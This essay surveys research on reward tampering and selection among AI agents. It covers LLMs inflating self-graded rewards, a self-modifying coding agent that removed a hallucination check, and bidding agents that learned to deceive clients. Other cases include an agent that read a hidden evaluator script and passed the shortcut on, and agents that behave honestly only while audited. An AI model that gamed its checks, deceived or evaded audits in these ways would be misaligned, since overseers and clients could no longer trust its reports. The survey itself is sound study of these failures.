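The private and the payer-visible signal are identical if an agent's own grade of its work serves as its reward. Africa and Ting study this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, starting with a lemma about when tampering is the best action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the lemma has these conditions:

- Tampering brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
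- Honest work on the task brings an expected reward of at most *r*, which is below 1.
- The agent can tamper in every state.

With discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step collects 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. An agent that works honestly for one step receives at most *r* for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so it loses at least 1 − *r*. This bound doesn't depend on γ, so patient and impatient agents both tamper. The loss is small for an agent that is good at its task (0.1 if *r* is 0.9) and large for a poor one (0.8 if *r* is 0.2).

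The proof is short and sound, but its third condition excludes starvation. An agent that has run out of energy can't tamper, so the lemma applies only while something keeps the agent running. It shows what a supported agent will prefer, but not whether that preference will cause it to lose its support.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In a second, called "Selfgrade", the model graded its own answers, and its grade was the reward. A third, called "Honest", used the same self-grading prompt, but the outside measure alone set the reward. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of rewarding the model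 for its grade from the effect of having it grade itself.

On summaries, Llama's self-graded reward rose to nearly 1.0, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. Under outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20, so the self-grading model's retained output was roughly 0.25 (0.05/0.20). If resources were allocated by self-grades, the self-grading model would receive about five times as much as the other model for a quarter of the output. It would receive a quarter as much if they were allocated by the outside measure.

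Tampering didn't always replace doing the task, however. Mistral reached 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades. This is consistent with the lemma, since a model can give a correct answer and a perfect grade in the same action. Inflation was much smaller where the right answer was clear. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but by only about 0.20 on film reviews.

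In the Honest condition, the model's grades for its own summaries still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, although it gained nothing from the higher grades. Allocating resources by self-report on such tasks would therefore give agents too much even without tampering. Africa and Ting acknowledge that two small models and three tasks are a narrow basis, and that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. Their models also didn't compete for anything. The experiment supports the claim that self-graded reward can diverge from performance, but a model of competition has to add how this divergence affects survival.

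### Copying by score

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code to produce new agents. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks parents from it. An agent's chance of being picked rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. A high score therefore makes an agent more likely to have descendants, whether or not the score reflects real ability.

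The aim of a side experiment was to stop the underlying language model from claiming to have used software tools when it hadn't. The best genuine solution scored 1.67 out of 2. Another variant scored 2.0 after only two rounds of modification, but it had removed something the check needed to detect false claims, without fixing the problem. If the chance of selection were proportional to score and the two agents had the same number of offspring, the variant that defeated the check would become a parent about 1.2 times as often as the genuine solution.

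Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the checking code, so they hid it. They report only one such variant in detail, from a run that tested each agent on three tasks, so the case is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Selecting agents by score also produced real progress in their main experiments, where the share of problems solved on a standard coding test rose from 20% to 50%. Allocating resources by reported results can work well as long as honest improvement is the easier way to raise the score.

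The variant had no private reward to fake. Its tampering affected only the measure used to decide which agents to copy, which makes it the reverse of Ring and Orseau's box. Older work with evolving programs has similar examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers, including one from Charles Ofria, who worked with small programs that copied themselves. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so multiplied faster. To study a different trait, Ofria tried to hold the speed of copying constant. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

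Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking each lineage's copying speed in the normal environment and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. These programs had no beliefs or goals, so selection can produce tampering with a test without any intent to deceive.

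Another of these anecdotes concerns software that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. The test compared each candidate's output with files containing the correct output, until one candidate deleted the files. The test then gave every candidate a perfect score, so the tampering brought no relative advantage. If a model of competition allocated resources by reported score, such tampering would give every agent the same amount, and the agents that spent least would gain.

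### Competing for a client's approval

Unlike these systems, the "Bidding Arena" in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has two language-model agents bid against each other for the same contract. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timetable. A client agent picks the winner from their public statements alone. An audit agent compares those statements with the private profiles, but its findings never affect the outcome, so the arena is a clear case of payment by report without enforcement.

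The 50 scenarios give bidders a reason to lie. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, which neither bidder can honestly offer. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

After a session, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six leading models of late 2025. With instructions that didn't mention deception, every model won more often after the rewrite and also lied in a larger share of its turns:

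| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Turns with a falsehood before | Turns with a falsehood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 0.08 | 0.44 | 52% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.04 | 0.36 | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.04 | 0.20 | 40% | 60% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent died or left copies. Deception was also common from the start, with at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Lying increased much less than wins did, so the agents probably also learned other ways to win bids.

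They also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini won every contract on the honesty-guided path, but it told falsehoods in about 40% of its turns and made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path. The honesty-guided agents were therefore not honest, so their results don't show how well an honest bidder would do. Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its bids after deception-guided rewriting and 67% after honesty-guided rewriting.

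The arena offers less evidence of self-deception. Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own statements and compared the answers with the auditor's. On the neutral and honesty-guided paths, agents identified all of their own deceptive statements. They missed some only on the deception-guided path, where Gemini identified 67% and Qwen 70%. The researchers interpret this as rationalisation that can grow into self-deception. But these agents were told that winning mattered more than ethics, and they may have classed a falsehood as a legitimate tactic while still representing the facts correctly. The arena mostly rewarded agents that deceived the client and kept an accurate view of themselves.

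Tampering is less attractive when honest work can also please whoever allocates the resources. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Five kinds of harmful content, including misrepresentation and disinformation, were measured, and harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. The absolute rates were often low. Llama's sales pitches won about 6 percentage points more often than an even split, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. With the same training method, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

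The simulated preferences had some basis in human ones, as people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Most of these gains must have come from persuasion that the checks counted as truthful. Bidders in the arena, by contrast, often had no honest offer that would satisfy the client. This fits Africa and Ting's lemma that agents gain most from tampering when they can earn little by honest work. A model of payment by report should therefore set the payoff from tampering relative to what honest agents can achieve, rather than as a fixed bonus.

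### Payers that audit

If payers check more work as tampering spreads, payment by report becomes more like payment by result, and self-deluding agents lose their advantage. Whether this happens depends on how much tampering the checks catch and how much they cost.

In the numerical example, suppose that an agent caught tampering receives nothing for that step. A self-deluding agent with a probability *c* of being caught then has an average of 10(1 − *c*) − 3 units left over. This falls to the honest agent's 3 units when *c* reaches 0.4, and the agent starves only when *c* exceeds 0.7. A world-directed agent that files false reports but still works full-time uses more resources, so lying stops giving it an advantage when *c* reaches only 0.2. Auditors have to catch the self-deluding agent twice as often to remove its advantage, because it does less work.

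These figures refer to the share of tampering caught, not the share of jobs audited. If an audit detects tampering half the time, the payer has to audit 80% of jobs to catch 40% of tampering. If it detects tampering only 30% of the time, even auditing every job isn't enough without an additional penalty.

Detecting cheating can greatly change the payer's measure of an agent's ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if detected cheating counts as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Its definition of cheating is broader than reward tampering, because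 it includes exploiting bugs and using forbidden strategies. Even so, a payer that paid for measured ability would pay for more than 20 times the task length if it missed the cheating instead of counting it as failure.

The cost of auditing creates a further problem. Suppose an audit costs the payer 2 units and always detects tampering, and each detection saves the payer the 10 units it would have paid the agent. Auditing a randomly chosen job is worthwhile only if more than 20% of agents tamper. Below that level, the payer saves money by stopping the audits, and tampering becomes profitable again. The share of tamperers would then tend to settle at or fluctuate around 20% rather than fall to zero. If audits missed half of all tampering, the level would be 40%.

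Economists have studied the same problem in law enforcement. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, contrasts two results. Gary Becker showed in 1968 that crime depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, so a severe penalty can make up for infrequent checks. George Tsebelis later showed that this holds if the chance of detection is fixed, but that if inspectors respond to the amount of crime, higher penalties lead to less inspection and leave the crime rate unchanged.

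The example gives the same result. If an agent that is caught also loses 10 units, catching it 20% of the time removes its advantage. The payer can therefore audit half as often, but auditing is still worthwhile only when 20% of agents tamper, so tampering stays at that level. Spengler notes that later work found that Tsebelis's result holds only under certain conditions. In the example, letting the payer keep the fine would reduce tampering to 10%, because each successful audit would be worth 20 units instead of 10. The payer could also commit to auditing slightly more than 40% of jobs, whatever it finds. Without the fine, this would remove the advantage of tampering at an average cost of about 0.8 units per job. However, the payer would have to keep paying for audits that find nothing, and would be tempted to stop.

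If tampering needs an accomplice, such as a grader that accepts false reports, it also matters whom the payer punishes. In Spengler's model of bribery, harsher penalties for officials who return a favour reduce corruption, while harsher penalties for people who offer bribes increase it. Fewer people then offer bribes, but officials return the favour so much more often that total corruption rises. This result depends on the model's details, but it suggests that penalising colluding graders may work better than penalising the agents they help.

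In a selection model, auditing can work without deterring anyone. Passive and blinded agents can't respond to the threat of an audit, but they lose income when caught and so leave fewer copies. A guarding agent can tell when an audit is coming and do honest work while it lasts, much as Ofria's programs behaved differently under test. Auditing will therefore tend to remove the agents that are easiest to catch and leave those that are best at avoiding detection. METR similarly warns that a drop in visible misbehaviour by future AI models could mean that they have learned to hide it. A selection model with a constant detection rate is likely to overestimate how long auditing will protect world-directed agents.

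## Specifying what is copied and how faithfully

An agent with spare resources can produce successors, but selection changes a population only through what those successors inherit. A selection model therefore needs a copying rule that specifies what passes from one agent to the next, how accurately, and who or what triggers the copying.

### What a successor can inherit

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, separate agents from replicators. A replicator is the thing whose frequency changes as a population evolves, and an agent carries one or more of them, as an animal carries genes. In a population with delusion boxes, several things could act as replicators:

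| What passes on | What the new agent starts with | What would reduce tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The same reward, but no skills | Rewards that a box can't satisfy |
| Learned policy | The parent's habits, including any use of the box | Removing agents that tamper |
| The tampering trick | Instructions for using the box | Deleting the instructions |
| A developer's design choice | Whatever opportunities the design leaves open | Changing the design |

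A network's design and its learned habits can be copied separately. A company that duplicates a trained network copies all of its habits almost perfectly. If the company instead trains a new network by the same recipe, the new network inherits only the design and has to learn everything else again. Whether a tendency to tamper is heritable may therefore depend on the ordinary engineering decision of whether to copy a network or train a new one.

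### Why removing tamperers may change nothing

Suppose that every new agent is the same reinforcement learner with the same box within reach. In the first generation, 60% of agents discover how to use the box, and agents that use it leave no successors. The next generation therefore descends entirely from the 40% that missed the box. Those agents missed it by luck and pass on the same learner, so 60% of every later generation will also discover how to use it.

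A second design has a reward that makes the box less attractive, so only 20% of its agents come to use it. On average, an agent of this design leaves twice as many successors as one of the first design (0.8 compared with 0.4, if each non-user leaves one). Starting from 1% of the population, the second design makes up about 91% after ten generations. Agents with the old reward can still discover the trick just as easily, but few of them remain. A design that kept the old reward but locked the box away could spread in the same way.

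Breeding more patient agents would not help much, because patience affects how well an agent protects a box, but not whether it wants one.

If agents pass on their learned policies, removing tamperers works for a while, because the survivors' successors start with policies that don't use the box. Some of them will still discover it later. This rediscovery acts like mutation, and the share of tamperers settles at the level where new ones appear as fast as selection removes them.

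### Rewards chosen for fitness

Selection on reward functions has a formal description, which goes back to work by Singh and colleagues, including *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). In the version that Abrantes and colleagues give, an agent learns under a reward function *R* in an environment *E*. Let *h* be the series of policies that it goes through as it learns, and *F* its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that makes expected fitness as high as possible:

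*R*\* = arg max<sub>*R*</sub> 𝔼[*F*(*h*, *E*)].

One would let the agent live and learn under each possible reward function, then keep the function that produced the most successful lives. The best reward function need not resemble fitness. An animal rewarded only for having grandchildren would starve before it received any useful feedback, but one rewarded for eating would start learning on its first day.

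By this standard, a reward function that leads its owner into a delusion box is bad whenever the box lowers fitness, because *F* depends on what happens outside the box. Selection could therefore favour rewards that are hard to fake, but, as in Tomasik's drug example, only if earlier agents had access to a similar box. The definition also holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, but Abrantes and colleagues point out that when every agent is learning, the best reward function for each one changes with its neighbours.

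### Simulated agents with inherited rewards

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let a population search for good rewards without any central judge of fitness. Their agents are discs in a walled, two-dimensional world. They move by applying force to their left and right sides, and eat food by touching it. An agent's reward at each step is

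*r* = *w*<sub>food</sub> × *n* + 0.01 × *w*<sub>act</sub> × |*a*|,

where *n* is the number of foods it eats and |*a*| is the strength of its movement. A child inherits its parent's two weights, with random changes, and 40% of its parent's energy. It does not inherit any skill. Each newborn starts with a random policy and learns to forage by PPO, the same training method that Metoyer used.

Each food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive costs 0.001 units per step, and movement costs a further 0.00002 × |*a*|. Energy *e* and age *t* determine an agent's chance of dying at each step, *h*, while energy alone determines its chance of having a child, *b*:

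*h* = 0.01/(1 + 0.02 exp(0.2*e*)) + 0.0000002 exp(0.000004*t*)

*b* = 0.0004/(1 + exp(−0.1*e*))

The first term of *h* represents hunger and the second represents old age. A well-fed agent has a child about once every 2,500 steps, and an agent with no energy is half as likely to have one at any step. Reward doesn't appear in either equation, so selection depends on what agents achieve rather than on how much reward they receive.

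Anyone reusing the equations should check them against the published code. The paper omits the minus sign from the birth formula, which would make births fall as energy rises, the opposite of what the text describes. The death formula also looks doubtful, because it would give an agent with the starting energy of 20 units a 0.48% chance of dying per step, about 14 times its chance of having a child. At those rates, a population should die out within a few thousand steps, yet Kanagawa and Doya's population stayed at 130 to 150 agents for about ten million steps.

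The copying was quite unfaithful. At each birth, both weights, which could range from −10 to 10, changed by a random amount drawn from a Cauchy distribution. Half of the changes were smaller than 0.02, but about 1.3% were larger than 1. The simulation lasted 300 to 400 generations. In 350 generations without selection, a typical lineage would drift by about 7 if the ends of the scale didn't stop it.

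All weights started near zero. In each of the five baseline runs, almost all food weights became positive, and most exceeded 4. With so much random drift, this agreement between runs is good evidence that selection favoured a reward for eating.

In three runs, the movement weights became slightly negative, which saves energy. In the other two, they became strongly positive, which wastes energy, since an agent moving at full force burns more than three times as much as one at rest. Kanagawa and Doya suggest, but did not test, that the positive reward gets newborns moving before they have found any food and becomes a disadvantage once they know how to forage.

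They then changed how easy food was to find, with the same rate of food supply throughout:

| World | Foods eaten per agent per step | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, somewhat lower than baseline |
| Smaller | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
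| Food clustered in the centre | 0.0039 | Almost no evolution | Almost no evolution |
| Food cluster that moves between corners | 0.00096 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Where food was plentiful, agents survived whatever their rewards were, so selection on rewards was weak. Selection on tampering would also be weak if agents had a very large allowance.

In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food that drained energy. In most runs the agents evolved a positive reward for eating it, though smaller than the reward for normal food, and still survived. An inherited taste for something harmful can apparently persist if it drains little energy compared with what the agent takes in.

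This tolerance had limits. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the energy needed for movement by half, five of ten test populations died out within about a million steps. When they doubled it, all ten did. A wasteful reward for movement is therefore likely to survive only where movement takes little energy.

### How far a movement reward resembles a delusion box

An agent with a positive movement weight can reward itself by moving, whatever is happening around it, and this reward could be much larger than the reward from food. The strongest possible movement has |*a*| of about 113, so a movement weight of only 1 would bring a reward of 1.13 per step. This is more than 200 times the average of 0.005 per step that an agent with a food weight of 5 would receive from eating 0.001 foods per step.

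Even so, the movement-lovers aren't tampering with their reward as Everitt and colleagues define it, because they collect an inherited reward without interfering with the process that produces it. They also bump into food as they move, so they feed themselves partly by accident, whereas an agent that could reward itself for sitting still would starve. In the terms used for self-deluding agents, the movement-lovers have a high retained output because their pleasure in moving happens to be useful.

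The simulation therefore gives some support to the claim that a self-supplied reward can last for hundreds of generations when selection depends on results, provided that collecting the reward brings in resources. The evidence is thin, since a two-to-three split across five runs could partly reflect drift. The world with a moving food cluster is more informative, because the movement weights there turned mostly negative in every run, although food was about as hard to get as in the baseline world. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that agents which move at random do well when food is spread evenly, but have to learn where to go when it isn't.

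### When parents adjust the rewards they pass on

A successor might also inherit what its parent learned about rewards. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) introduces a copying rule of this kind, called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). Its simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, mate and die in a three-dimensional world. They can also collect coins, which are useless to them. An Ent's reward weights start at 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and 0.3 for each coin.

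An Ent inherits these weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward from each source it should have collected by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the Ent's actual total with this expectation. If the Ent has collected more coin reward than expected, its child receives a slightly higher coin weight and a higher expectation. If it has collected less, both go down.

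On its own, this rule would make tampering worse. A mother with a delusion box would collect far more reward than expected and pass on a stronger taste for the box. The only check on this is that a distracted mother may have fewer children.

Bailey (2025), the journal version, tests which of these effects wins. Without any learning or reward updating, Ents survived when up to 30 coins fell every 10 seconds, but at 50 or more their populations always collapsed. They spent so much time collecting coins that they failed to eat and reproduce. Bailey then raised the supply gradually from 10 coins to either 107 (slow) or 150 (fast) over 10,000 simulated seconds, and let it continue to rise for as long again. He varied what the population could change in response:

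| What could change | Populations that survived, slow rise | Populations that survived, fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and body traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

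All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Learning delayed the collapse (from about 6,200 seconds to about 10,000 in the slow condition) but didn't prevent it, because the Ents were still learning to collect a reward that was killing them. In populations that survived by changing their rewards, the coin weight fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

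The rule could also increase a reward. When Bailey made the coins provide energy and fertility, their weight rose to the maximum of 1. When he made them mildly poisonous, it fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison with a faster rise in supply killed all 12 populations before they could adapt. In another experiment, Ents that had never seen a coin began with a coin weight near zero, and the weight stayed there for 20,000 seconds after coins appeared.

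These experiments show that a population can abandon a rewarded but harmful behaviour if its rewards are free to change. They are weaker evidence about competition between types, because the change comes partly from the mothers' adjustments rather than from selection alone, and because all Ents share one learned policy. An Ent with a low coin weight contributes to a slow change in what the whole population learns, but it doesn't behave more sensibly than its neighbours. If each agent had its own policy, restraint would benefit mainly the agent that showed it.

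The populations in which every trait could evolve adapted to the coins differently. In the slow condition, Ents evolved lighter bodies (a maximum mass of 13.6, down from 25) and shorter lives (118 seconds, down from 200), and reproduced when much smaller. In the run that Bailey describes, the population grew very large and eventually collected nearly all the coins without collapsing. Selection on self-deluding agents could similarly produce agents that need few enough resources to survive while they tamper, rather than agents that don't tamper.

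### Shortcuts that spread as shared knowledge

A tampering trick can also be copied without reproduction. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that write down lessons after each run for agents in later runs to read. In each run, one agent, the Planner, works on a task, while another, the Evaluator, decides what a complete answer would include and writes a script to measure it. The Planner isn't supposed to see this script.

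During development, a Planner working on a research-level mathematics problem found the hidden script, ran it, and adapted its solution to the script's checks. One of the lessons the agents recorded explained what the script checked for and advised including it. The system then gave this lesson to agents in later runs, as if it were ordinary experience.

Those agents didn't have to rediscover the shortcut or be copies of the agent that found it. Lessons can even pass between different models. In a separate experiment, Xie gave lessons written by Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to collect data on graphics cards. Sonnet's average coverage rose from 93.1% to 98.6% of the products it judged to exist, and the cost per run fell from $9.40 to $5.13. These lessons were legitimate, but agents could pass on a shortcut in the same way.

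Retiring the Planner would not have removed the shortcut from the record, because Xie's system never overwrites an entry. Later agents can only add a contradicting one. This preserves a record of what went wrong, but it also means later agents can still read the shortcut. As a remedy, Xie set the contaminated runs aside and moved each agent's files into a private directory that the other can't reach. The account covers a single incident and doesn't report how often later agents used the shortcut.

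A trick can spread through shared knowledge even though it harms every agent that uses it. Suppose that tampering reduces an agent's number of successors by 10%, that successors inherit the trick, and that each successor teaches it to an average of 0.2 other agents. In a population that would otherwise stay the same size, the number of tamperers grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per generation while they are rare. A modeller who counted only births would predict that the trick dies out.

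### World-directed agents need not aim to be copied

A world-directed agent has no use for a delusion box, but it may have no interest in successors either, and the resources it puts into its own projects cannot go into copying. With the earlier figures for payment by result, a guarding agent with a retained output of 0.8 that puts its whole surplus into copies would multiply faster than a world-directed rival that puts more than about 42% of its surplus into projects.

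The guarding agent may not want copies, though. Ring and Orseau's survival agent cares only whether its own program keeps running. A copy might help guard the box, but it would also use resources and might become a rival. If reproduction is a choice, both types may rarely reproduce. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, this problem doesn't arise because agents with enough energy reproduce automatically. A modeller who adopts such a rule assumes that agents will turn spare resources into offspring whatever their goals.

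Abrantes and colleagues designed an agent that does aim to be copied. At each step, its reward is the sum, over all living agents including itself, of the share of its genes that each one carries. An agent with four exact copies and no other relatives would receive 5. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist later, discounted by how far in the future they are.

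In a grid world where agents gathered food and could attack each other, this reward produced behaviour that a survival agent would never choose. The agents first attacked everyone they met, but later learned to recognise and spare relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take some of their food. Lifespans shortened and the population grew.

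Families trained in this way also drove rival families to extinction. The contest shows how differently an agent behaves when its copies matter more to it than its own survival. It doesn't show that copy-directed agents would defeat world-directed ones, because the rivals also aimed for large families and differed in their training method.

An agent whose goal is to make copies can still delude itself. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is possible only in a simulation, where the program can count every gene correctly. A real agent would have to rely on some report of the number of copies, which it could inflate as much as it liked with a delusion box. A selection model therefore needs separate settings for whether an agent can satisfy itself with false inputs and how much of its surplus it devotes to successors.

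### Natural selection or domestication

How AI systems will be copied is itself in dispute. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they will undergo natural selection and become selfish as a result. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a reply by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Individuals in a population differ.
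2. These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring inherit differences that affect fitness.

Hendrycks thinks AI development will meet all of these conditions, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. In nature, altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or where individuals can return favours. He doesn't expect such circumstances to apply to very advanced AI, so he expects ruthless systems to win.

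Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions, but argue that a process can do so and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations along several scales. In the most typical cases of natural selection, copying is accurate but imperfect, most variations are small, and individuals inherit their traits from only a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, replace entire designs, and can often predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want.

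The conditions establish that selection will happen, but they don't determine which traits it favours. To predict those traits, Hendrycks also has to assume that copying depends mainly on what the systems obtain for themselves. This is doubtful while companies decide which models to train and run, so Boudry and Friederich's reply is more convincing on this point. Since they share his concern about systems that "go feral" and escape this control, the disagreement is largely about which copying rule will apply.

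If Hendrycks is right, a modeller can use something like Kanagawa and Doya's rule, in which agents with more resources have more successors, which differ slightly from their parents. Passive self-deluding agents would soon disappear. Guarding agents could persist, and the most successful agents of either type would be those that turn the largest surplus into copies.

If domestication is the better description, the number of copies depends on what developers want and can measure. An agent can have many successors without seeking them. Boudry and Friederich mention that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, and livestock owe their numbers largely to farmers. Developers who discover a delusion box could remove it from the next version in one step, and their competitors could copy the fix without waiting for any agents to die out. An unnoticed box would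 be copied just as efficiently. A model of this process should copy agents almost perfectly within each version and change them deliberately and substantially between versions, with those changes depending on how much of the tampering developers detect.

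## Using market models in which false beliefs and patience compete

An agent that misjudges the world may lose its resources to rivals that judge it more accurately, whatever rule governs copying. Economists have studied a related contest between traders with false beliefs and traders with accurate ones. They derived a formula for which traders end up with the wealth, and their work shows that patience can sometimes make up for false beliefs.

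### The market selection hypothesis

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses which behave as if they maximise their returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources and survive only with outside support. Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to investors in the 1960s, arguing that traders who forecast well would grow richer and that their wealth would pull prices towards the truth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis and note that economists long believed it without investigating it formally. People have similarly accepted the claim that selection removes wireheads without investigating it formally.

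Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, provided one of the main formal results. If traders have the same discount factor and some of them have correct expectations, then every trader who survives has correct expectations. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies and allowed discount factors to differ. They found that beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives, under these conditions:

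- Markets are *complete*, which means that traders can bet on every possible event.
- The total endowment, meaning all the goods available at each step, is *bounded*. It always stays between a fixed minimum above zero and a fixed maximum.

### How mistaken traders lose wealth

Blume and Easley's 2008 survey illustrates the result with a simple market. At each step, either event A or event B happens, with fixed probabilities. Traders can buy a security that pays 1 unit if A happens, or one that pays 1 unit if B happens. They have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption is worth the same whether they are rich or poor.

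A trader with discount factor β does best by consuming a fraction 1 − β of its wealth at each step and investing the rest. It divides the investment according to its beliefs, so a trader that gives A a 60% chance puts 60% of the money on A. The price of each security is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each invests. All traders pay the same price, so the price cancels out of the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's. After each step, that ratio is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors and by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the event that happened.

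Suppose that A and B are equally likely. An accurate trader believes this and has a discount factor of 0.95. A mistaken trader gives A a 60% chance and has a discount factor of 0.98. After one A and one B, in either order, the mistaken trader's wealth has changed relative to the accurate trader's by a factor of

(0.98/0.95)<sup>2</sup> × (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.064 × 0.96 ≈ 1.022.

Its false belief cost it 4%, but its extra saving gained it 6.4%, so it came out ahead.

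### The survival index

The survival index expresses this trade-off as a single number for each trader:

*s* = ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *p* is the true probability of an event, *q* is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all events. The sum is the *relative entropy* of the trader's beliefs from the truth, which is 0 for correct beliefs and grows as they get worse. The first term is negative because β is below 1, and it is closer to 0 for more patient traders. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses its whole share of consumption.

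The accurate trader in the example scores ln 0.95, or −0.051. The mistaken one scores −0.020 for patience and loses another 0.020 for its false belief, which gives −0.041. Averaged over many steps, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's doubles about every 65 steps, and it ends up with all the wealth. The price of security A then settles at 0.6, although the true probability is 0.5, so in this case selection makes the price permanently wrong.

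Patience can offset only fairly small errors. This table shows how patient a mistaken trader would have to be to match an accurate one with a discount factor of 0.95:

| Probability given to A (truth 0.5) | Relative entropy | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| 0.65 | 0.047 | 0.996 |
| 0.7 | 0.087 | None is high enough |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | None is high enough |

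A trader who gives A a probability of 0.99 scores below −1.61 however patient it is, because the logarithm of a discount factor can't be above 0. It could outlast an accurate trader only if the accurate trader were extremely impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.2. A trader who is certain of A and puts nothing on B loses everything the first time B happens.

If two traders tie for the highest index, as they would with equal patience and beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6, neither vanishes. Each holds nearly all the wealth at some times and almost none at others. Both count as survivors under the index, but an agent that must pay for its own servers might not last through a period with almost no wealth.

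The theory behind the index is well supported when beliefs are fixed, as they are here, but less so when traders both learn and differ in patience. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 paper's theorems about the second case.

### Where accurate traders can lose without being less patient

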